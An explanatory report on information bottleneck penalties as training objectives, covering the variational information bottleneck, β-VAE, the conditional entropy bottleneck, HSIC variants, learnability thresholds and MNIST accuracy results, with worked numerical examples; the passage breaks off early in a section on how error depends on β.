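# Information bottleneck penalties as training objectives: the variational information bottleneck and β-VAE

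## What does it mean to penalise the information in a representation?

An information bottleneck penalty is a term added to a neural network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The term grows with the amount of information that the network's internal code carries about its input, so training tends to remove information that does not help with the task. Two methods brought this idea into deep learning. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, applied it to classifiers with a method known as VIB. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, applied nearly the same penalty to a network that learns to reconstruct images, hoping that the network would encode properties such as position, size and colour each in a separate coordinate of the code.

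A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a picture of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. Most neural classifiers output a probability for every class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is 0.11 if the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

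A large network can push this loss close to zero on its training examples by fitting their chance features, and then do much worse on new examples. This is called overfitting, and anything a designer adds to training to reduce it, such as a penalty on large weights, is called regularisation. *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) gives the usual reason for regularising through information. Most of the variation in an image comes from "nuisance factors" that have nothing to do with the label, and flexible networks fit chance correlations between these factors and the labels. If the code no longer contains the nuisance factors, the network can't fit those correlations.

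### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy, H(X), measures how uncertain a random quantity is. Measured in bits, it is the average of −log₂ p(x) over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a number drawn evenly from {1, 2, 3, 4} has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is mostly predictable. If natural logarithms are used instead, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

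Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning the other:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

where H(Z|X) is the average entropy that Z still has once X is fixed. Suppose X is a fair bit and Z is a copy of it that comes out flipped one time in ten. Z alone has 1 bit of entropy. Given X it has 0.47, so I(X;Z) is 0.53 bits. If the copy never flips, the mutual information is the full 1 bit, and if it flips half the time it is zero. The measure is symmetric, so Z reveals exactly as much about X as X does about Z.

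The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are equal. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because its value depends on the direction. The divergence from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten to a fair coin is 0.53 bits, while the divergence from the fair coin to the biased one is 0.74 bits.

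The figure 0.53 turns up twice for a reason. Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence:

I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)).

In the flipped-bit example, Z takes one of its two values with probability 0.9 once X is known, but overall it takes each with probability 0.5. A code carries a lot of information about the input when different inputs produce clearly different distributions over codes, and none when every input produces the same distribution. The penalties in VIB and β-VAE both approximate the mutual information between the input and the code.

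### The information bottleneck

The objective behind both methods comes from *The information bottleneck method* (1999), in which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek set out to define the *relevant* information in a signal. Rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, finds the shortest code that keeps the error below a limit, but someone must first choose how to measure the error, and that choice determines which features the code preserves. Nobody knows the right measure for speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, yet it preserves the words.

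Their solution was to let a second variable, Y, define relevance. If the purpose is speech recognition, Y is the transcript; if it is to identify the speaker, Y is the speaker's identity. The task is then to find a code Z that keeps information about Y and discards the rest of X:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The first term rewards prediction. The second charges for every bit that Z holds about the input, at a price β.

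The formula assumes that the encoder produces Z from X, possibly with some randomness, without access to the label Y. Statisticians write this as a Markov chain, Y – X – Z, meaning that Z is independent of Y given X. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) can then exceed neither I(X;Y) nor I(X;Z). The encoder therefore cannot add information about the label that the input lacked, and any information Z contains about Y also counts towards I(X;Z), which the objective penalises.

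The ideal result is a "minimal sufficient" representation. A representation Z is sufficient when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that it predicts the label as well as the whole input does. It is minimal when no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). Achille and Soatto note that the bottleneck objective recovers this ideal as β approaches zero. Larger values relax it, giving up some information about the label to reduce I(X;Z). According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, the original proposal was intended to allow this relaxation, since most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic.

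Tishby and colleagues put β on the prediction term, minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), so a large β gives a detailed code. Alemi and colleagues put β on the compression term and point out the difference in a footnote. Each β is the reciprocal of the other, so 20 in the older convention is 0.05 in the newer one. The rest of this report uses the newer convention, in which a larger β means more compression.

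### A worked example

Let X be a number drawn uniformly from {1, 2, 3, 4}, and let Y be its parity, odd or even. X has 2 bits of entropy and Y has 1. The table shows scores for five possible codes.

| Code Z | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) | Score | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β | 0 |
| The parity of X | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 |
| The parity, flipped one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53(1 − β) | 0.27 |
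| Whether X is above 2 | 0 | 1 | −β | −0.5 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A representation that keeps all of X predicts parity perfectly, but it is penalised for a bit that the task never uses. An empty representation has no penalty but doesn't help predict parity. Keeping only the parity is better than keeping all of X whenever β is above 0, and better than keeping nothing whenever β is below 1, so it is the best of the three when β is between 0 and 1. Above 1, keeping nothing is best, because the penalty on each useful bit is larger than the improvement in prediction it brings.

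There is something odd about this example, though. β is supposed to be a dial between prediction and compression, yet turning it from 0.01 to 0.99 leaves the best code unchanged. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the same thing happens whenever the label is an exact function of the input. Their proof takes one line. For β between 0 and 1,

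I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

The first step holds because I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y), and the second because I(Z;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of Y. A code that keeps exactly Y reaches the upper limit at every β. The codes in between, such as the noisy parity in the third row, tie for the best score only at β = 1, where they all score zero. So varying β cannot trace out the trade-off curve, which gives the greatest possible I(Z;Y) for each limit on I(X;Z).

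Kolchinsky and colleagues think that many, perhaps most, real classification problems fall under this result. In a typical training set each image occurs once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image. Slight noise in the labels makes little difference, because the best codes then all lie near the same point. But the result concerns exact optima. Training a real network optimises an approximation over a limited family of encoders, so β can still change what the network learns.

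By the same analysis, ordinary cross-entropy training corresponds to β = 0, because lowering cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y) but does not penalise I(X;Z). At β = 0, a representation that keeps all of X scores as well as one that keeps only its parity, so the loss does not favour dropping the useless bit.

### Why the objective was hard to use

For a long time researchers could solve the bottleneck problem in only two kinds of case. In the first, all the variables are discrete with few values. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best encoder then satisfies

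p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β),

here with β converted to the newer convention. An input x tends to go to a codeword z when the two imply similar predictions about Y, so the method groups inputs by what they predict. The right-hand side depends on the encoder too, through p(z) and p(y|z). The algorithm therefore starts from a guess and updates the three distributions in turn until they stop changing.

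This algorithm works for clustering words, but it needs a table of p(x,y) with a row for every possible input. A 28-by-28 image whose pixels are each black or white has about 10²³⁶ possible values. For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals over all x, which generally can't be computed. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed the bottleneck as a theory of deep networks in 2015 but included no experiments. Alemi and colleagues attribute the lack of experiments to this algorithm, which is infeasible for deep networks.

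In the second solvable case, X and Y are jointly Gaussian. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives an exact solution, in which the best code is a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise. Here β does control how much information the code keeps. As β falls, directions of X enter the code one at a time, each at its own threshold, starting with the direction most predictable from Y. In one of the paper's examples, Y accounts for only 5% of the variance of X along the best direction, and the optimal code stays empty until β drops below 0.05. But a linear projection is a poor encoder for photographs, and the relation between pixels and labels is far from Gaussian.

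### The variational autoencoder

The tools that removed this obstacle came from work on generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The VAE assumes that a hidden vector z is drawn from a simple prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and that each data point x is then drawn from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. A neural network called the decoder computes p(x|z).

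Training should make the observed data probable, which means raising log p(x), a quantity that statisticians call the evidence. Computing it requires an integral over every possible z, and with a neural decoder that integral is intractable. Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, which takes x and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. In the standard version this is a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, so the code is noisy by design. They then maximised a quantity that is never larger than the evidence:

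log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to x when z comes from the encoder, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the true distribution of z given x, so the bound tightens as the encoder gets closer to that distribution.

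For Gaussians the KL term has a simple formula. Each coordinate contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) nats.

The penalty on a coordinate grows as μ moves away from 0 and as σ shrinks below 1. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior, so it has no penalty and carries no information about x. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is confined mostly to a narrow range of values and has a penalty of 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits.

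The remaining difficulty was the sampling step. Training a network means computing how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and a random draw from a Gaussian offers no direct way to ask how the result depends on μ and σ. General-purpose estimates of that gradient existed, but they were too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling rewrote the draw as

z = μ + σε,

with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian that has nothing to do with the weights. If μ = 2, σ = 0.1 and ε happens to be −0.5, then z = 1.95. Raising μ by a little raises z by the same amount, and raising σ by a little changes z by ε times as much. The randomness now enters as an outside input, and gradients pass through the formula as through any other layer. This is the reparameterisation trick. In their experiments one draw per data point was enough, with batches of 100.

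The KL term in the ELBO matches the formula for mutual information given earlier, except that a fixed prior p(z) replaces the true overall distribution of codes. This substitution avoids an intractable integral, which made the information bottleneck practical to use in deep learning.

### Several versions in one year

Several groups arrived at the combination almost at once. In May 2016, Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, replaced the bottleneck objective with a computable lower bound. They were interested in models of early sensory processing and used linear and kernel encoders, not deep networks. A month later, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind, in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, multiplied the KL term of a VAE by an adjustable β. They cited the idea from neuroscience that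 the brain's visual system reduces redundancy, and reported results at β = 4 on synthetic images of simple shapes. Largely the same group developed this into the β-VAE paper of 2017.

Achille and Soatto, at the University of California, Los Angeles, registered their report on "information dropout" on 6 November 2016. The method builds on dropout, a common regulariser that sets randomly chosen activations in a network to zero during training. Information dropout instead multiplies each activation by continuous random noise, whose strength the network sets separately for every input, and adds a penalty that rises as the noise gets weaker and lets more information through. In one test, they pasted handwritten digits over photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. As β rose, a second classifier identified the digit less accurately from the network's code, while accuracy on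 the photographs improved until β grew too large. They also showed that a VAE is the special case of their loss in which the target is the input and β = 1.

VIB also appeared in late 2016. Alemi and colleagues describe the information dropout paper as concurrent and most closely related to their own, and credit Chalk, Marre and Tkacik with finding the same bound independently. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017) presented an early version of the method in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* at a 2016 workshop and learned of the other three papers only afterwards. By their account, those three bound the prediction term in the same way and differ mainly in the reference distribution that stands in for the true distribution of codes. VIB uses a standard Gaussian, Chalk's group uses a heavier-tailed distribution that favours sparse codes, and information dropout uses a distribution matched to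 the network's activations. Kolchinsky and colleagues instead estimate the distribution from the data, which should be more accurate but takes more computation.

Alemi and colleagues presented VIB at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Toulon in April 2017, and β-VAE appeared at the same conference.

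## How is the penalty turned into a loss for a classifier?

The two mutual information terms in the bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), can't be computed exactly for a deep network. Alemi and colleagues replaced I(Z;Y) with a lower bound and I(X;Z) with an upper bound. The resulting expression is a lower bound on the true objective, so increasing it raises the minimum value the true objective can have.

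### The two bounds

Only the encoder, p(z|x), is free to vary. Together with the data, it determines p(y|z), the true probability of each label given a code, and p(z), the overall distribution of codes. Both are hard to compute because each requires an integral over every possible input.

The information about the label is

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)],

where E is an average over inputs, their labels and their noisy codes. VIB puts a second network, the decoder q(y|z), in place of p(y|z). For any given code, this swap lowers the average log-probability by exactly KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)), which is never negative. So

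I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

The last term is the negative cross-entropy. H(Y) depends only on the labels, not the weights, so Alemi and colleagues drop it from the loss. The bound underestimates how informative a code is when the decoder is poor, and it tightens as the decoder improves.

The information about the input is the average over x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)). Here VIB puts a prior r(z), usually a standard Gaussian, in place of p(z). Splitting a logarithm shows what this does:

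log [p(z|x)/r(z)] = log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + log [p(z)/r(z)].

Now average both sides over inputs and codes. The left side becomes the KL divergence from encoder to prior, the first term on the right becomes the mutual information, and the second becomes another KL divergence:

average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The left side is therefore an upper bound on I(X;Z). It exceeds I(X;Z) by the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, and the loss penalizes this mismatch with the same weight as the information.

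Putting the two bounds together and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

loss = E[−log q(y|z)] + β × average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

This is ordinary cross-entropy, computed on a noisy code, plus β times the KL term.

### What the KL term costs

The Gaussian formula from the VAE applies here unchanged, so a coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 again costs 3.81 nats. A vaguer coordinate, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9, costs far less:

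½(0.25 + 0.81 − 1 + 0.21) = 0.14 nats.

At β = 0.001, a typical setting, these penalties add 0.0038 and 0.00014 to the loss. Both are small compared with the cross-entropy of 0.11 for a correct class with probability 0.9. But the penalty is summed over coordinates, so a code with 256 coordinates like the first one would have a penalty of 975 nats. That would add 0.97 to the loss, much more than the cross-entropy.

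The penalty's derivative is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, these are 2 and −9.9, so reducing the penalty moves the mean towards zero and, much more strongly, increases the noise. The cross-entropy term counteracts this wherever the decoder relies on that coordinate. Otherwise, the coordinate drifts to μ = 0 and σ = 1 and carries no information about the input.

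The mismatch can make up most of the KL term. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a one-coordinate code gives every image in the first class μ = 2 and every image in the second μ = −2, with σ = 0.1 throughout. The code identifies only the class, which is 1 bit of information, or 0.69 nats, but the KL term is 3.81 nats. The other 3.11 nats are mismatch, because the codes form two narrow peaks while the prior has one broad peak at zero. With means of ±1 and σ = 0.3, the KL term would be only 1.25 nats, and a code would land on the wrong side of zero only about four times in 10,000. So the network can cut its penalty by two thirds with almost no loss of information.

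The KL term is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of bits in a code. On a training set of 60,000 distinct images, I(X;Z) cannot exceed log₂ 60,000, or about 16 bits, because that is enough to identify the image. If the KL term is above 16 bits, it must include some mismatch between the distribution of codes and the prior.

### One training step

Alemi and colleagues' main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. One step of training goes as follows.

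1. Take a batch of 100 images with their labels.
2. Pass each image through the encoder, which outputs 256 means μ and 256 raw numbers a. Turn each raw number into a standard deviation, σ = ln(1 + e^(a−5)), which is always positive.
3. Draw 256 values ε from a standard Gaussian and compute z = μ + σε, coordinate by coordinate.
4. Pass z through the decoder, here a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns ten scores into ten probabilities. Take the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct digit.
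5. Sum ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) over the 256 coordinates and multiply by β.
6. Add the results of steps 4 and 5, average over the batch, compute the gradient and move the weights of both networks a small distance against it.

This method extends an ordinary classifier with a second set of outputs, noise and the sum in step 5. As in the VAE, one noisy draw per image is enough.

The −5 in step 2 means that a raw output of zero gives σ = 0.0067, so training starts with almost no noise. Kolchinsky and colleagues found that their nonlinear version of the bottleneck trained better with little noise at first, since heavy noise would obscure the gradient of the prediction term. But for a larger set of photographs, Alemi and colleagues chose an offset that started σ near 1.

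After training, the network can classify an image from one noisy code, from the mean alone, or by averaging its predictions over several noisy codes. Alemi and colleagues averaged over 12. If β is zero, noise can only harm the predictions, and they observed that the encoder shrinks σ towards zero, making the network nearly deterministic.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

In the two-spike example, the code is already ideal because it holds only the class. VIB still penalises it, partly for mismatch and partly for the one bit that the classifier needs. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (CEB; Fischer, 2020) rearranges the objective to penalise only information that the label does not account for.

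The rearrangement uses conditional mutual information, I(X;Z|Y), which is what the code still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label. In the parity example it is 1 bit for a code that keeps the whole number and zero for a code that keeps only the parity. Because Z depends on Y only through X, the information about the input splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

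Substituting this into the objective gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y).

For β below 1, dividing by 1 − β does not change which code is best. It leaves

I(Z;Y) − [β/(1 − β)] I(X;Z|Y).

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, write the new weight β/(1 − β) as e^(−ρ), so ρ = ln[(1 − β)/β]. Unlike β, ρ weakens the penalty as it increases.

| β | ρ | Weight on I(X;Z\|Y) |
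|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.047 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.73 | −1 | 2.72 |

Up to this point the objective is the same as before, only written differently. The change comes with the bound. To bound I(X;Z|Y) from above, CEB needs a reference distribution for the codes of each class, q(z|y), which it learns along with everything else:

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|y)].

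The CEB loss is cross-entropy plus e^(−ρ) times the right-hand side. The penalty uses the label only during training. The encoder doesn't take the label as input, so the trained network can classify new images without it.

Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck than VIB. VIB compares the codes of all classes with a single prior, while CEB compares the codes of each class with a separate reference. In the two-spike example, references centred on 2 and −2 with σ = 0.1 match the codes exactly, so the penalty falls from 3.81 nats to zero, the true value of I(X;Z|Y).

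This advantage depends on VIB having a simple prior. If VIB used a mixture of the CEB references, weighted by class frequency, its mismatch would be no larger than the average mismatch in CEB, because mixing distributions in the same proportions never increases the KL divergence between them. Fischer expected CEB to do better more because of how the prior is learned. The labels influence a VIB prior only indirectly, through the codes, so training may not find the right mixture. CEB still performed better when Fischer gave the VIB models a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians.

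The CEB penalty is also easier to interpret than the VIB penalty. Fischer's target, the "minimum necessary information", is a code for which I(X;Z), I(Z;Y) and I(X;Y) are all equal, so it holds all the information the input has about the label and nothing else. The surplus information, I(X;Z|Y), is then zero. If the CEB penalty is 3 nats, the code carries at most 3 nats of surplus. The same value of the VIB penalty could come from surplus, mismatch or information about the label.

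Fischer and Alemi's version is simple enough to add to an existing image classifier. They take the features f(x) just before the last layer as the mean of the code, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and learn one mean vector m_y for each class. When two Gaussians both have unit variance, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their means, so the penalty becomes

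e^(−ρ) × ½‖f(x) − m_y‖².

At ρ = 3, a code whose mean lies 2 units from its class mean adds 0.10 to the loss. The penalty therefore pulls the codes for images of the same class towards their class mean. The noise cannot shrink in this version, so the network has to keep the class means well apart for the classes to remain distinguishable. At test time, Fischer and Alemi turn off the noise and use the code's mean.

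They also tried replacing the separate decoder with a classifier built from the class references using Bayes' rule, with q(y|z) proportional to q(z|y)p(y). It assigns each code to the class whose reference makes the code most likely, after weighting by class frequency. With this "consistent classifier", the decoder and the references cannot disagree about where a class lies.

### Other bounds and other measures

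Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, returned to the H(Y) that VIB drops. Their loss subtracts the entropy of the decoder's predictions, capped at H(Y):

loss = cross-entropy + β × KL term − min{H(Y), entropy of q(y|z)}.

This bound is tighter than the usual VIB loss only because that loss leaves out H(Y). Adding H(Y) back in full would give a bound at least as tight as this one, and training would be identical to VIB training because H(Y) is a constant and has no gradient. Any practical difference must therefore come from the entropy term acting as a regulariser. Weingarten and colleagues compare this term to the confidence penalty, an earlier method that discourages a classifier from being too sure of its answers.

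With ten equally common classes and no KL term, the new loss is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of only about 0.48 and the other nine share the rest evenly. The correct class still gets the highest probability, so accuracy need not suffer, but the probabilities no longer mean what they do in an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new loss reached 75.5% accuracy at β = 0.001, compared with 73.7% for VIB and 77.2% for the unmodified network.

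Other methods avoid a fixed prior altogether. The nonlinear information bottleneck of Kolchinsky and colleagues estimates I(X;Z) from the distances between codes in a batch. The encoder outputs a point f(x) and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². Leaving out a correction for the width of the estimator, the estimate is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖²/2σ²)].

For each point, the inner sum measures the fraction of the batch that lies close enough for the noise to blur it with that point. In the two-spike example this fraction is one half for every point, so the estimate is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is exactly right. The estimate doesn't depend on where the spikes lie, as long as they are well apart. But the method compares every pair of points, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size, whereas in VIB it grows linearly. Kolchinsky and colleagues use a separate,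 larger batch for this term because the estimate is poor for small batches when the code has many coordinates.

Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, gave up mutual information entirely. They replaced both terms of the objective with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence based on similarities. For a batch of m examples, compute a table K_X of the similarity between every pair of inputs and a table K_Z of the similarity between every pair of codes. The estimate is

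tr(K_X H K_Z H)/(m − 1)²,

where H is a matrix that subtracts the averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value is high when similar inputs tend to have similar codes. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian of the distance, the underlying quantity is zero only if inputs and codes are independent.

HSIC needs neither a prior nor added noise. It stays finite even for a continuous input and a noise-free code, whose mutual information is typically infinite. But HSIC is not measured in bits or nats, and its value depends on the distance at which two points stop counting as similar, which must be chosen. Computation again grows with the square of the batch size. Ma and colleagues used HSIC to train each layer of a network separately, without passing gradients back from the layers above.

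In *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) returned HSIC to the role that the KL term has in VIB, as a penalty added to cross-entropy. They trained the network in the ordinary way, but for every layer they added a penalty on HSIC between input and code and a reward for HSIC between label and code, each with its own weight. They proved that, under some technical conditions, HSIC between input and code limits how much the network's output can vary. Reducing it alone would flatten the predictions, so the loss also needs the reward for HSIC between label and code.

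### When the penalty stops all learning

A code that ignores its input scores zero on the bottleneck objective, whatever β is. Another code scores higher only if I(Z;Y) is greater than β I(X;Z), that is, if the share of its information that concerns the label is greater than β. Each dataset sets an upper limit on this share, which encoders can approach. If β is above that limit, ignoring the input is optimal, so even a perfectly trained network would learn nothing.

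Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) derived this threshold in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. They use the older convention for β, so the values below are the reciprocals of theirs. If the label is an exact function of the input, a code that keeps only the label has a share of 1, so the threshold is 1. Label noise lowers the threshold. For two equally common, well-separated classes whose labels flip at random with probability p, their formula gives a threshold of (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.36 with 20%, and 0.04 with 40%.

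Wu and colleagues tested the predicted threshold of β = 0.36 with VIB networks on MNIST zeros and ones, with 20% of the training labels flipped. Accuracy on the true labels was no better than guessing for every β above 0.31 and rose sharply just below that value, so the prediction was slightly too high. A network's limited capacity can explain a gap in this direction, because failing to fully separate two classes has the same effect as noisier labels. Consistent with this, learning required a smaller β when they cut the hidden layers from 512 units to 128.

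For more general data, the threshold depends on the part that is easiest to learn. Take any subset Ω of the inputs, making up a fraction p(Ω) of the data. Wu and colleagues proved that the threshold is at least

[Σ_y p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(Ω) − 1].

This ratio is high when the subset is large, nearly all its examples share one label, and that label is rare elsewhere. The subset with the highest ratio is called the "conspicuous subset". A related formula applied to all ten MNIST digits picked out a group of easily recognisable ones.

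The formula also gives a way to estimate the threshold with little computation before training any bottleneck model. One trains an ordinary classifier, sorts the examples by the probability it gives to each class in turn, and searches each sorted list for the block with the highest ratio. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% label noise, this method predicted a threshold of 0.954. In a sweep of VIB models, the largest β that gave better than chance performance was also 0.954. The threshold is close to 1 despite the noise because the cleanest large group of examples sets it, and the average example has little influence.

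In other experiments, networks collapsed at β well below 1, the threshold the theory suggests for clean labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues' networks collapsed at about 0.45 on MNIST. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, with ρ from −1 to 5, and every network with ρ below 1 (β above 0.27) ended at chance accuracy. In the original VIB experiment on MNIST, the error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01.

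Several things could contribute. Fischer and Alemi blame limited capacity, following Wu and colleagues. Kolchinsky and colleagues point to practical details of optimisation, including imperfect estimates of mutual information and a restricted family of encoders. In VIB the KL term also includes mismatch, so the network is penalised for more than its information, whereas the theory assumes a penalty on information alone. It is unclear which of these explains a hundredfold gap in the VIB experiment. In practice, a theoretical threshold of 1 is little help in choosing a safe β.

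Training can also get stuck at an empty code when β is below the threshold. Wu and colleagues proved that the empty code is a stationary point at every β, where the gradient is zero because a small step away changes neither mutual information term to first order. The risk is greatest at the start of training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use the code. Cross-entropy then puts little pressure on the encoder to keep information, while the KL term pulls it towards the prior from the first step.

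The usual remedy is annealing: starting with the penalty almost off and gradually strengthening it. For CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi began at ρ = 100, where the weight is effectively zero. They lowered ρ to 10 over two passes through the data, waited until the network exceeded 20% accuracy, and then moved to the final value over one more pass. On ImageNet, they went from ρ = 100 to the target over the first 12,000 steps. They report that annealing makes training with strong penalties much easier and does not seem to hurt the final result. It helps a network avoid the empty code when a better one exists, but it cannot change the threshold, and the CIFAR-10 networks with ρ below 1 still collapsed.

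### When the label is an exact function of the input

With noisy labels, β controls how much information the code keeps, as intended. Suppose two classes are equally common and 10% of labels are flipped. A code that copies the true class keeps 1 bit of information about the input, and 0.53 bits of that are about the observed label. A noisier copy keeps less information, but a larger share of it is about the label, up to a limit of 0.64. As β rises from 0 to 0.64, the best code therefore becomes gradually noisier until it carries no information.

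This gradual change disappears when the labels are exact. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that one code is then best at every β between 0 and 1. The trade-off curve rises in a straight line with a slope of 1 until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. Since each bit adds β to the penalty, the best code keeps either every useful bit or none, and no value of β singles out a point partway up the line.

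Their remedy is to square the penalty:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

The penalty for each additional bit now increases with the number of bits already in the code. On the sloping part of the graph, both quantities equal r, so the score is r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β), or at H(Y) if that is smaller. For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so a β of 0.5 should select a code with 1 nat, and a β of 2 should select one with 0.25 nats.

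Kolchinsky and colleagues compared the two penalties on MNIST, using their distance-based estimate and a code with two coordinates so they could plot it. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of result. At β = 0, the network kept about 8 nats, far more than it needed to identify the digit. With any positive β up to about 0.45, the codes formed ten tight clusters, one per digit. Beyond that, they merged into one. The squared penalty also gave intermediate codes, with ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

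The objective controls how much information about the label an intermediate code keeps, but it does not favour groupings that a person would find meaningful. In one run with three clusters, the digit 1 had a cluster to itself, the digit 7 had another, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. All ten digits are about equally common, so the objective gives nearly the same score to any split into eight, one and one, whether or not the digits in a cluster look alike. Even a code that outputs the correct label with some fixed probability, and a constant otherwise, does just as well and can reach any point on the sloping line.

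Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Someone who wants the whole trade-off curve needs the squared penalty or something like it. For someone who wants the smallest code that preserves the label, as Fischer does, it can be an advantage. Kolchinsky and colleagues say the ordinary penalty is robust for that purpose because the exact choice of β does not matter.

But with VIB's fixed Gaussian prior, the choice of β matters even when the labels are exact. In the two-spike example, moving the spikes inward and widening them reduces the mismatch with the prior but causes occasional errors, and the best compromise depends on β. Alemi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted a two-coordinate code for MNIST. As β rose, the noise around each image grew relative to the distances between images, and the classes began to overlap. At a critical value of β, the code collapsed and lost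 almost all information about the digit.

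## Do classifiers trained this way do better on new data?

Alemi and colleagues first measured VIB's accuracy on MNIST. They wanted a network with room to improve, so they chose one that takes the 784 pixel values as a list, with no information about which pixels are neighbours. It misclassified 1.38% of the 10,000 test images without a regulariser and 1.13% with VIB at β = 0.001.

They also tested dropout, the confidence penalty and label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Pereyra and colleagues had already published results for all three on the same architecture.

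| Method | Error in Alemi and colleagues' runs | Error published by Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

VIB's lead over the best published figure is 0.04 percentage points, or four test images. The two figures for the confidence penalty differ by 0.19 points, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to slightly different training settings. Those settings therefore made almost five times as much difference as the choice between VIB and the confidence penalty.

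VIB's lead of 25 images over the unregularised network is more convincing, although an error count of 113 in 10,000 has a standard error of about 11. The final runs also used all 60,000 non-test images for training, which left none for choosing β. If the test results guided that choice, they slightly overstate VIB's accuracy on new data. Alemi and colleagues conclude only that VIB is a decent regulariser by itself, and say that showing it to be the best one "would require much more experimentation".

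### How the error depends on β

When β is very small, the test error on MNIST is clearly higher than the training error, so the network is overfitting. Its code then has almost no noise, so it behaves much like an ordinary classifier.

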